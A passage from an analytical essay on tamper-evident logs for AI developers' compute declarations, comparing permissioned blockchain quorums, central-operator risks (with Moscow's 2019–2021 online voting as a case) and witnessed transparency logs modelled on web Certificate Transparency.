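At most two of those three are faulty, so at least one is honest, and an honest validator doesn't vote for two conflicting blocks in the same round. Two such blocks therefore cannot both collect five votes. A quorum of four would not give this protection, because two groups of four might share only one member, and that member could be dishonest. A quorum of six would let two silent parties stop the log, whereas a quorum of five can still be reached without them.

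The guarantee fails once three parties misbehave. Suppose A, B and C conspire while A is leading. A sends D and X a block that records 2.4 × 10²⁵, and sends Y and Z a block that records 2.4 × 10²⁴. A, B and C vote for both blocks, so each has five valid signatures, and the ledger has two histories for as long as the conspirators can keep D and X from communicating with Y and Z. The same three can also stop the log by switching off their validators, since the other four are one short of a quorum.

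| Parties acting together | Can they stop the log? | Can they create two valid histories? | Can they change the membership by simple majority? | Can they sign blocks alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Only if they keep the honest parties apart | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Only if they keep the honest parties apart | Yes | No |
| 5 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

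Requiring five signatures per block lets each side check the other. The four developers can't add a block without at least one regulator, and the three regulators can't add one without at least two developers. The three regulators together, or any three developers, can also stop new blocks from being added.

The Brazilian network also began with seven institutions, according to *Plano de governança da rede blockchain* (Freitas, Santos and colleagues, 2024). A chart in *Brazil Blockchain Network (RBB)* (Rede Blockchain Brasil, 2024) places two of them, BNDES and the social security data company Dataprev, in the federal executive. If each of the seven ran one validator, a president who controlled both bodies could neither rewrite the ledger nor stop it. No ministry database offers that protection. However, the network's two founders can veto its decisions.

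The fourth column of the table shows a weakness in the default settings. A block needs five signatures, but under Besu's standard voting method more than half of the validators can add or remove a member. In the example that means four, so the four developers, A, B, C and D, could remove Z on their own. The remaining six validators would need only four signatures for a block, so the developers could then add blocks without any regulator and remove X and Y as well. The regulators could prevent this only by switching off their validators before Z's removal took effect, which would halt the log. Besu also lets members write their own membership rules, so the seven could require a majority of developers and a majority of regulators for every change.

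### What an outvoted party keeps

Suppose that in 2028 everyone except regulator X agrees to replace the block that contains A's declaration. The six have more than enough signatures to build a new version of the ledger, and X can't stop them. But X still has its own copy of the 2026 block, with at least five signatures on it, at least four of them from other parties. The replacement block also needs five signatures, all from those six parties. The two sets of signers therefore overlap by at least

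4 + 5 − 6 = 3 parties

So X can show a court two contradictory blocks, both signed by the same three parties. This is better evidence than the stored root in the earlier example, which only A signed. But if A had put only a hash of its figure on the ledger, X might still be unable to prove what the figure was.

*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows how far such proofs extend. In Castro and Liskov's protocol with seven validators, even if as many as four are dishonest, the messages received by one honest validator are enough to prove three of them guilty. This requires validators to sign every message, although the protocol's ordinary security does not. If they sometimes use message authentication codes, which take less computation but don't prove to outsiders who sent a message, even the combined records of all the honest validators are not enough to prove anyone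 guilty. The paper did not analyse QBFT. It points out that a split can begin during a change of leader, where the misconduct is harder to trace, so X would do well to keep the individual votes as well as the finished blocks.

These methods fail when five or more of the seven validators are dishonest. Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues (2021) built a prototype for that case in *IA-CCF*. It stores the validators' signed votes in the ledger itself and gives whoever submits an entry a receipt. With seven validators, the receipt would carry signatures from five and bind them to the whole ledger up to that point. If someone later produces a receipt that the ledger contradicts, an auditor can identify at least three of the validators responsible, even if all seven were dishonest. This requires an authority, such as a court, that can compel the members to hand over the ledger and punish them if they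 refuse.

Receipts don't help when validators stop responding. The prototype assigns no blame to validators that withhold a receipt, and any ledger of this kind has the same difficulty. A party that signs two histories leaves proof that it did so, but if A, B and C stop voting, they can claim the network failed.

### Independent failures and true entries

The limit of two faulty parties is useful only if a third is unlikely to fail at the same time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in any given year an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over each party's validator. A log with one keeper is then at risk in 5% of years. For seven validators that fail independently, the chance that three or more fall in the same year is

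35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴ + (smaller terms for four to seven) ≈ 0.4%

But if all seven run the same program, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in it, the risk is back to at least 5%. Castro and Liskov state that they assume validators fail independently. To make this hold against deliberate attack, they recommend that each validator run a different implementation of the program and a different operating system, with its own password and administrator. Adding more computers under the same members does not help because, as Shamis and colleagues point out, machines controlled by one member don't fail independently. If each of the seven parties ran ten validators, the ledger would still have only seven independent members.

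Collusion is also a failure of independence, and using different operating systems can't prevent it. Yaga and colleagues write that people on a blockchain still have to trust that users are not secretly colluding, that the cryptography is not flawed and that the software has no bugs.

Neither voting nor hashing shows that an entry is true. Moniz proves only that an accepted block passes a test the members chose beforehand. For the AI log, that test could compare the compute figure with the declared parameters and tokens, but A could still pass it by understating all three consistently. The signatures would then prove that the validators accepted the same false declaration from A in 2026. This would help a later prosecution, but it would not show that the declaration was false.

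### Whether developers and regulators are really adversaries

Advocates of a shared ledger assume that the parties distrust each other, but Hyperledger Besu's *Proof of authority consensus* recommends proof-of-authority protocols for participants who know each other and have "a level of trust between them". The Linux Foundation adds that private-sector blockchain projects typically join partners with aligned interests. Both positions can hold if each party suspects some of the others, without knowing which, but still expects at least five of the seven to behave. Whether that expectation is reasonable for AI depends on what each log entry contains.

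The advocates' argument is strongest for completion dates. Under the 60-day rule, B, C and D are at a disadvantage if A backdates its entry. A would need four accomplices to rewrite the date, or two to create a second version of the ledger's history. Any rival that joined in would help A get ahead, unless A helped it in return.

Compute totals are different because every developer gains from reporting a low one. If B complains that A left out its discarded runs, B invites the same question about its own. The industry guidance that Casper and colleagues criticise leaves out discarded branches of development, which suits all four developers. Each could declare a low figure from the start, so none would need to rewrite any records. Only the regulators have opposing interests here, and they have no independent source for the figures.

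Nationality can also matter more than role. If A, B and X are from the same country and its government wants to conceal a military training run, those three could stop or split the log. The members could reduce this danger by limiting each country to two validators, but AI development may be too concentrated for that. If all four developers were in one country, two would have to give up their validators.

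Regulators sometimes share a developer's interest in hiding an entry. If regulator X ignored developer A's declaration, both would want the entry removed, but the other five parties could outvote them. A worse case would be a theft of model weights that exposed poor security at all four developers after all three regulators had approved the safeguards. No party would then have a reason to object to removing the entry.

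Even so, a conspiracy among the members would have to last as long as the record matters, which for the European compute files is ten years. Companies fall out in that time and governments change. Each of the seven has a copy with the others' signatures and could expose them by producing it. If none does, only someone outside the group who kept a copy could expose the conspiracy. In Brazil, anyone can run a computer that reads the network's ledger without asking permission, according to Rede Blockchain Brasil. AI developers probably wouldn't accept that for their own log unless it held only hashes.

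## The case that a central operator brings the problem back

A block can carry a quorum of five signatures without five organisations each having decided to approve it, because one company may have written the software for all five, hosted their machines or stored their keys. Critics of permissioned ledgers therefore want to count the organisations that can control the validators, and they often find only one.

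To apply this argument to a particular abuse, list every way of carrying it out and count how many separate bodies would have to cooperate in each. The smallest number is the ledger's real protection. In the example, changing developer A's declaration by vote takes five of the seven parties. If one firm hosts all seven validators, changing it through the host takes one:

protection against rewriting = min(5 by voting, 1 through the host) = 1

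A ledger's independence is limited mainly by the control point that the fewest parties share, but the others matter too, since each allows different abuses.

### Seven control points

Controlling membership is the most direct way for a central operator to control the ledger. *Constraints and Benefits of the Blockchain Use for Real Estate* (Konashevych, 2020) describes a design in which one "supernode" keeps the list of authorised validators. The supernode can withdraw every authorisation except one and have the remaining validator rewrite the ledger. An operator could also use this control more subtly, by admitting two subsidiaries of one developer as separate members or turning away a regulator that asks difficult questions.

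Whoever writes and updates the software decides which blocks validators accept. An update could make validators accept a second declaration from A under the old date. Nobody would have to break a hash function, because the update would have changed the program that checks the hashes.

Someone also has to receive entries and order them. When the leader rotates, as in the voting procedure described earlier, a hostile leader can delay an entry only until the next one takes over. The sole operator of a separate ordering service could delay it for longer. If A reports on 1 March that it has finished a model but the service doesn't record this until 10 March, A's 60-day wait ends on 9 May instead of 30 April. The operator could also drop the entry.

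Moscow's city government had this kind of control over Active Citizen, its platform for votes on local matters such as street and park names. Estecahandy (2023), in *The Democratic Illusion through the Technological Illusion*, explains that the city wrote the votes to a master node (a node is a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger), and the other nodes copied them. Those nodes could check that nobody changed the votes afterwards, but not that the city had recorded them correctly.

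A hosting company can switch off the validators it runs, restore an old copy of the ledger or read the disks, which may hold signing keys. A body that generates or stores keys for the members can sign in their names without touching their machines. Konashevych and Poblet, discussing public registries, assume that a permissioned ledger's administrator will keep the key to the system and grant the permissions. They noted in 2018 that there was no standard procedure for handling a stolen key.

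An operator that controls read access can show outsiders an out-of-date copy of the log, or cut observers off when they most need to see it.

Finally, a government may be able to order any of these bodies to use its powers, perhaps in secret. Seven parties with separate hosts and different software are still exposed to a single authority if they are all in one country. Adding members from other countries can fix this in a way that better engineering can't.

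### Five validators on one host

Suppose A, B, C, X and Y rent machines from a cloud company, H, while D and Z run their own. Each party has its own account and signing key. But the five renters' keys are on H's machines, because validators vote every few seconds and can't wait for a person to approve each signature. In 2028, A bribes an employee of H.

1. The employee copies the five keys.
2. A signs a new declaration of 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations with the 2026 date.
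3. The employee puts it into a replacement for the 2026 block and signs the block with all five keys.
4. The employee rebuilds and signs all the later blocks to match.
5. The employee loads the new history onto the five hosted validators.

The replacement meets the quorum of five, although B, C, X and Y never agreed to it. D and Z still have the original block and can show that the two conflict, but their evidence implicates the wrong parties. At least five parties signed the original, including at least three of the five hosted parties. All five hosted parties appear to have signed the replacement, so at least three appear to have signed both blocks. H's name is on neither block, and X and Y might look like conspirators to a court.

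A software supplier could do the same without stealing any keys. If the five parties automatically install updates from one vendor, the vendor can send them a program that signs the replacement block. The parties could reduce this risk by first installing each update on no more than two validators and checking how those validators behave. That would catch an update that misbehaves right away, but not one written to wait until everybody has installed it.

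With the 5% yearly risk per validator from the earlier illustration, the chance of losing five or more of seven independent validators in the same year is

21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + (smaller terms for six and seven) ≈ 0.0006%

If five of them share a host that is just as easy to take over, the risk is at least 5%, roughly 8,000 times as high.

To stay within the limit of two faulty validators, the parties could not let any supplier serve more than two of the seven. They would need at least four hosting companies and four separately written programs. Finding four hosts should be easy, but paying for four programs that follow exactly the same rules would be much harder. The seven parties would therefore probably end up sharing a weakness in their software.

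### The critics in their own terms

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology, warned in *Blockchain overview* that in permissioned ledgers run by a consortium, "leading users often in effect control the blockchain" (Digital Transformation Agency, 2019). It said this usually removes the perceived benefits of decentralisation. The agency now marks the guide as outdated, pending a revision in 2026, and has no formal position on blockchain.

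The warning is about how consortia behave in practice, regardless of their rules. In the AI log, developer A might have far more engineers than regulator Z. A could offer to host Z's validator, write the updates and draft the membership rules, and Z might gladly accept. A would then control a second validator without any change to the voting rules.

The agency's companion guide, *Do you need blockchain?* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2019), contains a test much like the one for Brazilian public managers and illustrates it with a group of nations choosing where to keep sensitive nuclear accounting records. But the agency added that many blockchains need a single entity or a formal arrangement to administer them, which may cancel the benefit of distributing the data.

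Konashevych argues more strongly that permissioned ledgers are centralised by design. A node or group of nodes controls who creates and validates blocks, so users must rely on the owner's goodwill, as they do with the databases governments have run for decades. Konashevych looked at property projects in seven countries, including Honduras, Georgia and Sweden, and found no outstanding success. Permissioned ledgers had no advantage over other centralised databases "in terms of decentralization", though Konashevych thinks they can be useful in the private sector.

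On this view, a privately run blockchain is an ordinary shared database with a grander name, which is fair when one owner appoints all the validators. It fits the seven-party log less well because, under Besu's standard method, the validators themselves vote on membership and no supernode can dismiss them. Konashevych treats control by a group much like control by one owner, but the difference is important when the group consists of rivals and regulators who would expose one another. The description fits the log again if all the parties depend on H.

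### Moscow's voting ledger from 2019 to 2021

Moscow's online elections are the clearest public case of a ledger with many nodes and one operator. The city's Department of Information Technology built the system for the council elections of 8 September 2019, when it covered three districts and used software from the Ethereum blockchain. *Experience and Prospects of Remote Electronic Voting* (Buzin, Isavnin and colleagues), a discussion among nine Russian specialists, reports that in one district the independent candidate Roman Yuneman won the paper vote but lost the online vote by 665 votes, and so lost the seat by 84.

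*Falsification of electronic voting*, by opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, describes at least three breakdowns that day, lasting about four hours in total. A court rejected Yuneman's challenge, finding that the disruption could not have affected the voters' will. The foundation also says that observers had no access to a node. Officials did release the decryption key, possibly by accident, and journalists used it to examine the votes, as Meduza's *Technical difficulties* recounts.

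For the 2020 vote on amending the constitution, the city switched to Exonum, a platform for permissioned ledgers. In *How Moscow organized voting on blockchain in 2020*, Polyakov (2021), who headed the department's ledger team, describes six nodes, two in each of three data centres. The department switched off one data centre in a test to check that the others could carry on. This arrangement protected the vote against power cuts but not against the department itself. The seventh "node", for observers, was only a website where they could view and download encrypted results. Polyakov wrote that the next steps would be a full observer node and anchoring, which means publishing the ledger's hashes on a public blockchain outside the city's control.

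In the parliamentary election of 17–19 September 2021, about 1.9 million Muscovites voted online, nearly as many as at polling stations. Meduza's *Stop the steal, rock the vote* says the department ran the system together with a public monitoring committee headed by the radio editor Alexei Venediktov. The security company Kaspersky Lab helped design it. Kaspersky said the ledger ran in a geographically distributed data centre but did not say where, according to Current Time's *Moscow Voters Debate* (2021).

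Observers could follow the vote on restricted computers at monitoring points or on a website that the department controlled. The two sometimes showed different data, and Meduza says delays or faults on the website could have been the cause. At 20:00 on 19 September, observers lost access to their node. Russian Election Monitor's *Remote electronic voting* (2021) reports that officials first described this as a technical failure. It also reports that Stanislav Shakirov, of the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, said the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had revoked the access key. Denis Shenderovich, a local councillor from the opposition party Yabloko, said that no observer had regained access by 09:00, when officials published the printed results.

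#### The count

In eight of Moscow's 15 districts, candidates who had lost at the polling stations won once officials added the online votes. The ruling party, United Russia, took 29.4% of the paper vote and 44.8% of the online vote, according to Buzin and colleagues.

The observers' website showed that the system had issued 1,943,590 ballots but received 2,021,969, a difference of 78,379. The city attributed this to repeat voting. Voters could replace their vote, and only the last one counted, so that an employee who had voted in front of a manager could vote again in private. Venediktov said about 300,000 people had replaced their votes. Sorting out their final votes delayed the result by about 12 hours, and Kaspersky acknowledged that this had taken much longer than expected.

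Repeat voting could push the number of ballots received above the number issued, but the excess looks too small. If 1.89 million people voted and 300,000 of them did so at least twice, the system should have received at least 2.19 million ballots. Either the public figure left out many of the repeat votes or the totals counted different things.

Meduza reports that Pyotr Zhizhin downloaded and analysed the website's database and found no trace of repeat votes. Even with the hashes from one voter's two repeat votes, he couldn't connect them to a single ballot. More than a third of the encrypted ballots had no decrypted version. He concluded that the city could not have calculated the result from the data it published. The Anti-Corruption Foundation says the department used a second ledger, which observers could not see, to identify each voter's last ballot.

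It is well established that one city department administered the system, that outsiders could not check how it removed replaced votes, and that the published data were not enough to reproduce the result. Whether anybody changed votes is still disputed. The foundation alleges that about 250,000 votes were false. Venediktov said the monitoring committee's own audit had found no hacking or fake votes, and called the system "honest, transparent, secure".

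The statistical evidence suggests fraud but also has innocent explanations. United Russia gained most online in districts that usually favour the opposition, where a cheat would have needed the most votes. But opposition parties had told their supporters to vote on paper, and both critics and defenders of the online vote thought that employers had mobilised public workers to vote online. Meduza found a similar pattern in three regions that used a different system without repeat voting, and it found no direct evidence of fraud. The nine specialists disagreed. Dmitry Kuznetsov found no evidence of fraud in the official data but considered the data insufficient, while Boris Ovchinnikov was confident that somebody had used the system to cheat.

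The courts didn't settle the matter. Mikhail Lobanov, a losing candidate, asked a court to obtain the storage devices and have experts examine them. Aleksei Rybin, another of the specialists, says the court did not let the case reach that stage, and that the department sent two pages denying any violation. According to the foundation, candidates challenged the online results in all 15 districts and lost every time.

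These events support the critics' main point, because six nodes under one department gave the losing candidates almost no protection. The events don't show how a ledger would have worked if rival parties had run the nodes. Those parties would have kept their copies after 20:00, even if the observers lost access. But they still couldn't have reproduced the count unless they could also have checked the sorting of repeat votes. The AI log has a similar weakness. If regulator X calculates privately from the entries that A's model falls below a legal threshold, Y can't tell from even a perfect copy of the ledger whether X's calculation was correct.

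Six other regions voted online that year on a separate federal system. Vakarjuk, Snetkov and Willemson, in *Russian Federal Remote E-voting Scheme of 2021*, found that its cryptography let observers check the total against the encrypted votes, although individual voters couldn't check that the system had recorded their choice correctly. The state-backed telecoms company Rostelecom and the body that registered voters managed the system's four data centres. Its consensus procedure tolerated crashed nodes but not dishonest ones. A month after the election the public observation website was no longer accessible, so the check was of little use to anyone who hadn't already saved the data.

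### What has changed since 2021

Five days after the 2021 vote, the Central Election Commission announced a single national system without repeat voting for the next federal election, according to Russian Election Monitor. Artem Kostyrko, who led Moscow's developers, later promised tools that would let any citizen become an electronic observer, ForkLog reported.

Moscow also made electronic voting much harder to avoid. For the September 2024 council elections, voters who wanted a paper ballot had to apply in advance (Pertsev, 2024, *Kremlin Looks to Moscow in Switch to Universal Electronic Voting*). In the parliamentary election of 18–20 September 2026, 2.5 million of the first 2.8 million Moscow voters used an electronic ballot (Москва 24, 2026, *В голосовании на выборах в Москве приняли участие более 2,8 млн человек*). In 2021, critics could compare the online result with the paper vote,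 which is now a much smaller sample.

The long delay did not recur. Рассейкина (2026), in *В Москве завершился подсчет электронного голосования на выборах в Госдуму*, reported at 21:12 on the last evening that the electronic count was complete. A quick count leaves less time for interference after the polls close, but it is not evidence that the total is right. Meduza (2026), in *Proof that Russia’s 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections*, judged the vote the least fair parliamentary election under Vladimir Putin. That judgement covers the whole election and doesn't show that anyone tampered with the ledger.

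### Limits on an operator

Defenders of shared ledgers can reply that a central operator doesn't have to be as powerful as a sole owner. A law can limit what the operator does, as it does for Europeum, the public body that runs the EU's blockchain network. Members can inspect published code, and outsiders can hold copies outside the operator's control.

Ukraine's land registry project, launched in 2017, had some of these limits. It ran on Exonum, the platform Moscow later chose. Konashevych and Poblet report that the government controlled the nodes that wrote to the ledger, but the campaign group Transparency International kept a read-only node, and the project periodically recorded the ledger's hash on a public blockchain. Transparency International could not block a false entry, but it could show that the government had later changed an entry.

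Konashevych objects that anchoring depends on the goodwill of the log's owner, who can change its mind. The owner can indeed stop publishing new hashes, but other people will notice, and it can't withdraw the hashes it has already published. The objection is therefore much stronger against a promise to anchor than against a log that has been anchored for several years.

Open code is useful mainly to members who run it themselves. Moscow published part of its code, but Mikhail Klimarev, of Russia's Society for the Defense of the Internet, pointed out that the servers might not have been running the published version. Regulator X knows which version of the AI log's program it is using if it compiles the published code and runs it on its own machine, but publication helps much less if H runs the program for X.

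Legal limits on an operator depend on who enforces them. Moscow's losing candidates had a right to sue, but the courts never gave them the records they needed. A statutory operator in a country with independent courts would be safer, though regulators Y and Z might still worry about what that country's government could order the operator to do. The table shows where each safeguard would help the AI log.

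| Control point | What a sole controller could do | Legal duties | Open code | Outside copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Add allies or remove opponents | Help if the law fixes the rules | No help | Preserve evidence of the old membership |
| Software | Make validators accept false blocks | Help punish it afterwards | Helps if members run the published version | Expose rewritten entries |
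| Ordering | Delay or drop entries | Help if the law sets deadlines | Little help | Cannot show an entry that never got in |
| Hosting | Stop validators or copy their keys | Help punish it afterwards | No help | Preserve entries already copied |
| Keys | Sign in other parties' names | Help punish it afterwards | No help | Expose rewriting, but not false new entries |
| Read access | Hide the log or show an old version | Help if courts enforce access | No help | Preserve everything up to the last copy |
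| Legal orders | Force the operator to do any of these | Little help against the government that makes the law | No help | Help if the copies are abroad |

Outside copies protect against the most problems, but they work best against changes to old entries. They can fail to reveal delays, omissions and false new entries. A legal duty to record each submission by a deadline would address some of these, provided A gets a receipt it can use in court.

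This reply also weakens the case for a ledger at all. A law, published code and outside copies would restrain the keeper of an ordinary database in much the same way. The Digital Transformation Agency noted that agencies that only need to prove published data has not changed can use hashes, Merkle trees and publication in widely seen media. The extra protection from a permissioned ledger is that several parties must approve an entry before it is added, and the seven parties lose that protection if H can sign for five of them.

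## The case for a simpler log checked by outside witnesses

A third view is that one body can run the log, choosing the software, owning the machines and deciding the order of entries, as long as outsiders can prove misconduct from data it has signed. The parties then don't have to vote on entries. Crosby and Wallach designed their log on this principle, which has also been used on the web for more than a decade to monitor the companies that vouch for websites' identities.

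This kind of log is also much simpler to build than a consensus system. A Transparency.dev tutorial builds a server for looking up people's encryption keys, then uses fewer than 500 lines of code to add a log that would reveal if the operator had inserted false keys.

Suppose a technical agency, O, keeps the AI log for the four developers and three regulators, and nobody runs a validator. O may be honest, but someone could bribe or order it to help developer A.

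### Two proofs on a log of eight entries

The log now has eight entries, and E₂ is still A's declaration of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. O hashes each entry to get a₁ to a₈ and combines the results in pairs:

b₁ = H(a₁, a₂), b₂ = H(a₃, a₄), b₃ = H(a₅, a₆), b₄ = H(a₇, a₈)

c₁ = H(b₁, b₂), c₂ = H(b₃, b₄)

root₈ = H(c₁, c₂)

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. It works as it did with four entries, except that O now sends regulator X three hashes (a₁, b₂ and c₂) along with E₂. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes.

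A consistency proof shows that the log has grown without anyone rewriting its past. Suppose X last checked when there were six entries, and kept the root from that day:

root₆ = H(c₁, b₃)

O now sends c₁, b₃ and b₄. X uses them for two calculations:

H(c₁, b₃), which should equal root₆

H(c₁, H(b₃, b₄)), which should equal root₈

If O had changed E₂ since X's last check, c₁ would have changed too. O would have to send the old c₁ to pass the first test and the new c₁ to pass the second, but X uses the same value in both.

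*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives rules for producing both proofs for a log of any length. It also specifies one byte to put in front of the data when hashing an entry and a different byte when hashing a pair. Without that precaution, O might pass off a pair of hashes from the middle of the tree as an entry.

### Two logs that both pass

Neither proof rules out a split view. O could show X the real figure in E₂ and show regulator Y a figure a tenth as large, and both versions of the log would pass every test.

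But O can never undo the split. No consistency proof leads from X's root to any later version of Y's log, so O has to prevent the two regulators from ever comparing roots. If they compare roots for the same log size, they will have two contradictory statements, both signed by O.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that, because a log could show different clients different versions, "it is necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party". They mention "gossip", in which clients exchange the roots they have seen, but leave its design to others. Beshane identifies the same limit in the system of signed receipts described earlier. Without an external witness, the system can prove the integrity of the chain an auditor has seen, but not that no other chain exists.

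### What a witness does

A witness is an outside party that signs a log's root only after checking that the log has grown without rewriting its past. Readers then refuse any root that lacks enough witnesses' signatures. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification that several operators now follow, sets out the exchange. When O has a new root:

1. O sends the witness the new signed root, the size of the last version that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
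2. The witness checks O's signature and compares the stated size with its own records.
3. It verifies the proof. If the log hasn't grown, the root must be the same as before.
4. It saves the new root and returns a signature with the current time.

A witness that has signed X's version of the eight-entry log will therefore refuse to sign Y's. It must also check the new root and save it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could leave the witness with the older root saved, and O could then get it to sign a different continuation.

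The witness stores a single root for each log and never needs to read an entry, whereas a validator usually keeps the whole ledger. A university or a court could do the witness's job with few resources. So could developer B, without learning anything about developer A's models.

O could also hide E₇ and E₈ by showing Y the genuine six-entry log after the eight-entry one exists. The timestamps let Y guard against this by insisting on recent signatures. The protocol document includes a warning that a log must not be able to serve an out-of-date version to people who inspect entries, but the section on how those people should obtain the signed roots is still unfinished.

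### How many signatures are enough

Suppose the AI log has seven witnesses. Their threshold is five signatures, by the same overlap argument used to set a quorum of five for seven validators. Even if two witnesses are dishonest, O can't collect five signatures on each of two versions of the log unless an honest witness signs both.

In general, with n witnesses, f of them dishonest, and a threshold of k, any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, and this must exceed f:

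2k − n > f, and therefore k > (n + f)/2

Validators follow the same rule. The consensus protocol *FinWhale* (2026) uses a quorum of (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up, which also gives five for n = 7 and f = 2.

Niels Möller reached the result in 2023 by working through an attack on the mailing list of the log project Sigsum. An attacker with two versions of the log shows each one to half of the honest witnesses and gets all the dishonest ones to sign both. Dishonest witnesses may also refuse to sign anything, so the honest ones must be able to reach the threshold alone. Together these conditions require a threshold of more than two-thirds, such as three of four witnesses, five of seven, or seven of ten. A majority of five of eight fails with only two dishonest witnesses, because each version can collect their signatures and three honest ones.

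People sometimes choose a lower threshold anyway. Dahlberg (2025) suggested eight of 15 on the same list. Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and one witness could then present a split view, since each version would carry that witness's signature and seven honest ones. Requiring nine signatures would prevent this. But Möller agreed that eight was a reasonable start, because the easiest attack on those witnesses was probably a malicious software update, which could compromise all 15 as easily as one. Raising the threshold doesn't fix that weakness, which a shared host also creates for validators.

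A witnessed log is harder to split than a ledger. Three dishonest validators out of seven can split a ledger by themselves if they keep the honest parties apart, but three dishonest witnesses would also need O's signature on both roots. The log is easier to stop, though, because O can switch it off alone, while stopping the ledger takes three parties.

### Why payments need an order and most declarations don't

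Unlike witnesses, validators decide on a single order for entries from competing writers. That order can matter, for example with electronic money. Suppose someone with one coin signs payments to two shops. Both signatures are genuine, and either payment would be valid by itself, so which shop should get the coin depends on which payment came first.

A witnessed log could record both payments and later prove that the buyer cheated, but by then one shop would have handed over its goods for nothing. A bank avoids this by deciding the order itself. A currency without a bank needs some way for many parties to settle it between them, which is the job of consensus. (Strictly, if every account has one owner, it is enough to stop that owner from getting two conflicting payments confirmed. Nobody has to put unrelated payments in order.)

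We can test whether the AI log has this problem by swapping two neighbouring entries and checking whether either becomes invalid. If A's compute declaration and B's release record change places, both stay valid, because A's declaration doesn't use up anything B needs. A correction must follow the declaration it corrects, but A writes both and can show their order by including the declaration's hash in the correction.

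Dates matter more than order under the 60-day rule, and witnesses can establish dates. Suppose A files its completion notice on 1 March and later claims to have filed it on 1 February. The roots that five witnesses signed in February don't cover the notice, so the claim fails. Witnesses wouldn't catch a false notice that A filed on 1 February, before the model was finished, but seven validators would have accepted that notice too.

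Some AI rules would require the parties to agree on the order of log entries. Suppose a treaty lets the four developers use 10²⁷ operations a year between them, and 10²⁶ remain. A and B each claim 8 × 10²⁵. Either claim fits within the limit but the two together don't, so somebody has to decide which came first, and A and B might not trust O to do it. Votes on membership raise the same difficulty. A log that only records what each developer did doesn't need consensus, because it has no such conflicts.

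One argument for the shared ledger is that its validators also refuse improper entries before recording them. Giving this up matters little for compute declarations, because validators can check only the signature, the form and the arithmetic, and O's program can run the same checks in public. It matters more if an entry gives permission, for example to release a model. If O recorded a forged approval, witnesses would reveal it only after the model had been released.

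### What website certificates have shown since 2011

This approach has been tested longest on the web. When a browser connects to a site, the site presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to the site's domain name. Companies and other organizations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browsers accept certificates from any authority on their lists, so one careless or compromised authority endangers every site.

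In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used a false certificate for Google's domains to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar found the intrusion in July but didn't tell browser makers or the public. The Google certificate was discovered only at the end of August, when an Iranian user noticed a browser warning. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that site owners can check for certificates they didn't request.

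The logs soon exposed problems at a much larger authority, Symantec. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had not requested, issued under one of Symantec's brands. Symantec blamed internal testing and at first reported 23 test certificates. Further searching turned up 164 more for 76 domains, as well as 2,458 for domains nobody had registered. *Certificate Transparency*, part of the documentation for Chromium, the project behind Chrome, says the logs have revealed problems at many authorities, often problems the authorities didn't know about.

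Publication works only if somebody reads the entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, without the company's permission. The certificates were in public logs, but nobody noticed the problem until September 2025, and Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring had failed. If a company that runs such logs can miss certificates for its own address for over a year, regulator Z could easily miss an odd figure in a log that no one is assigned to read.

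#### Enforcement by refusal

Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a set time, and the authority puts these timestamps in the finished certificate. If they are missing, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning. Chrome first required this in 2015 for extended validation certificates, for which the authority also checks the site owner's legal identity. It then extended the requirement to Symantec's certificates, and later to every public certificate issued after April 2018, according to Chromium.

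Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days, and from three for those that last longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators. The logs don't coordinate, and they can contain different certificates in different orders. The web still works, which is good evidence that public declarations of this kind don't need consensus.

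The browser checks the logs' promises to publish a certificate but doesn't normally check that they were kept. Hardenize, a security monitoring company, points out that a certificate authority and two log operators could therefore collude to produce a certificate that works but never becomes public. One government might be able to compel all three. Most logs also run the same software, so one flaw might compromise several. Later checks can catch a broken promise. Laurie and colleagues treat it as evidence of misconduct if a log has signed a timestamp but can't produce an inclusion proof after the deadline.

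Enforcement also gives one company a good deal of power. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* says that Google may remove a log from Chrome "at any time, and for any reason". Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, recognises the logs on Chrome's list (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*), while Apple keeps its own list. Google has given up some control. According to its *Chrome CT Policy Update*, from version 100 Chrome no longer required a timestamp from one of Google's own logs. Google is still a central operator of sorts, in charge of membership, but it can't use that position to rewrite anybody's log, and other browser makers can draw up their own lists.

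An AI log would need someone to take on the browser's enforcement role. A cloud company could refuse to host a model that has no release record, or customers' software could reject it. It is harder to enforce the logging of training this way, because a developer that trains a model in secret doesn't have to show an entry to anyone.

#### Twenty-three failures

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases the log never added an entry it had promised to add. Five logs added entries late, five were down for days, and four each published roots that contradicted one another. The other three failures were a loss of data, a damaged entry and a stolen private key.

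Most of the failures Ayer lists had ordinary engineering causes. Six happened because operators added entries some time after promising to, and six because the storage system was unsuitable. Four have unknown causes, though Ayer suspects delayed adding there too. One was a security breach, and none involved an operator caught deceiving the log's readers. This record is reassuring about operators' honesty, but it also means that these logs have seldom been tested on the web against an operator who tries to deceive, which is what the AI parties would worry about.

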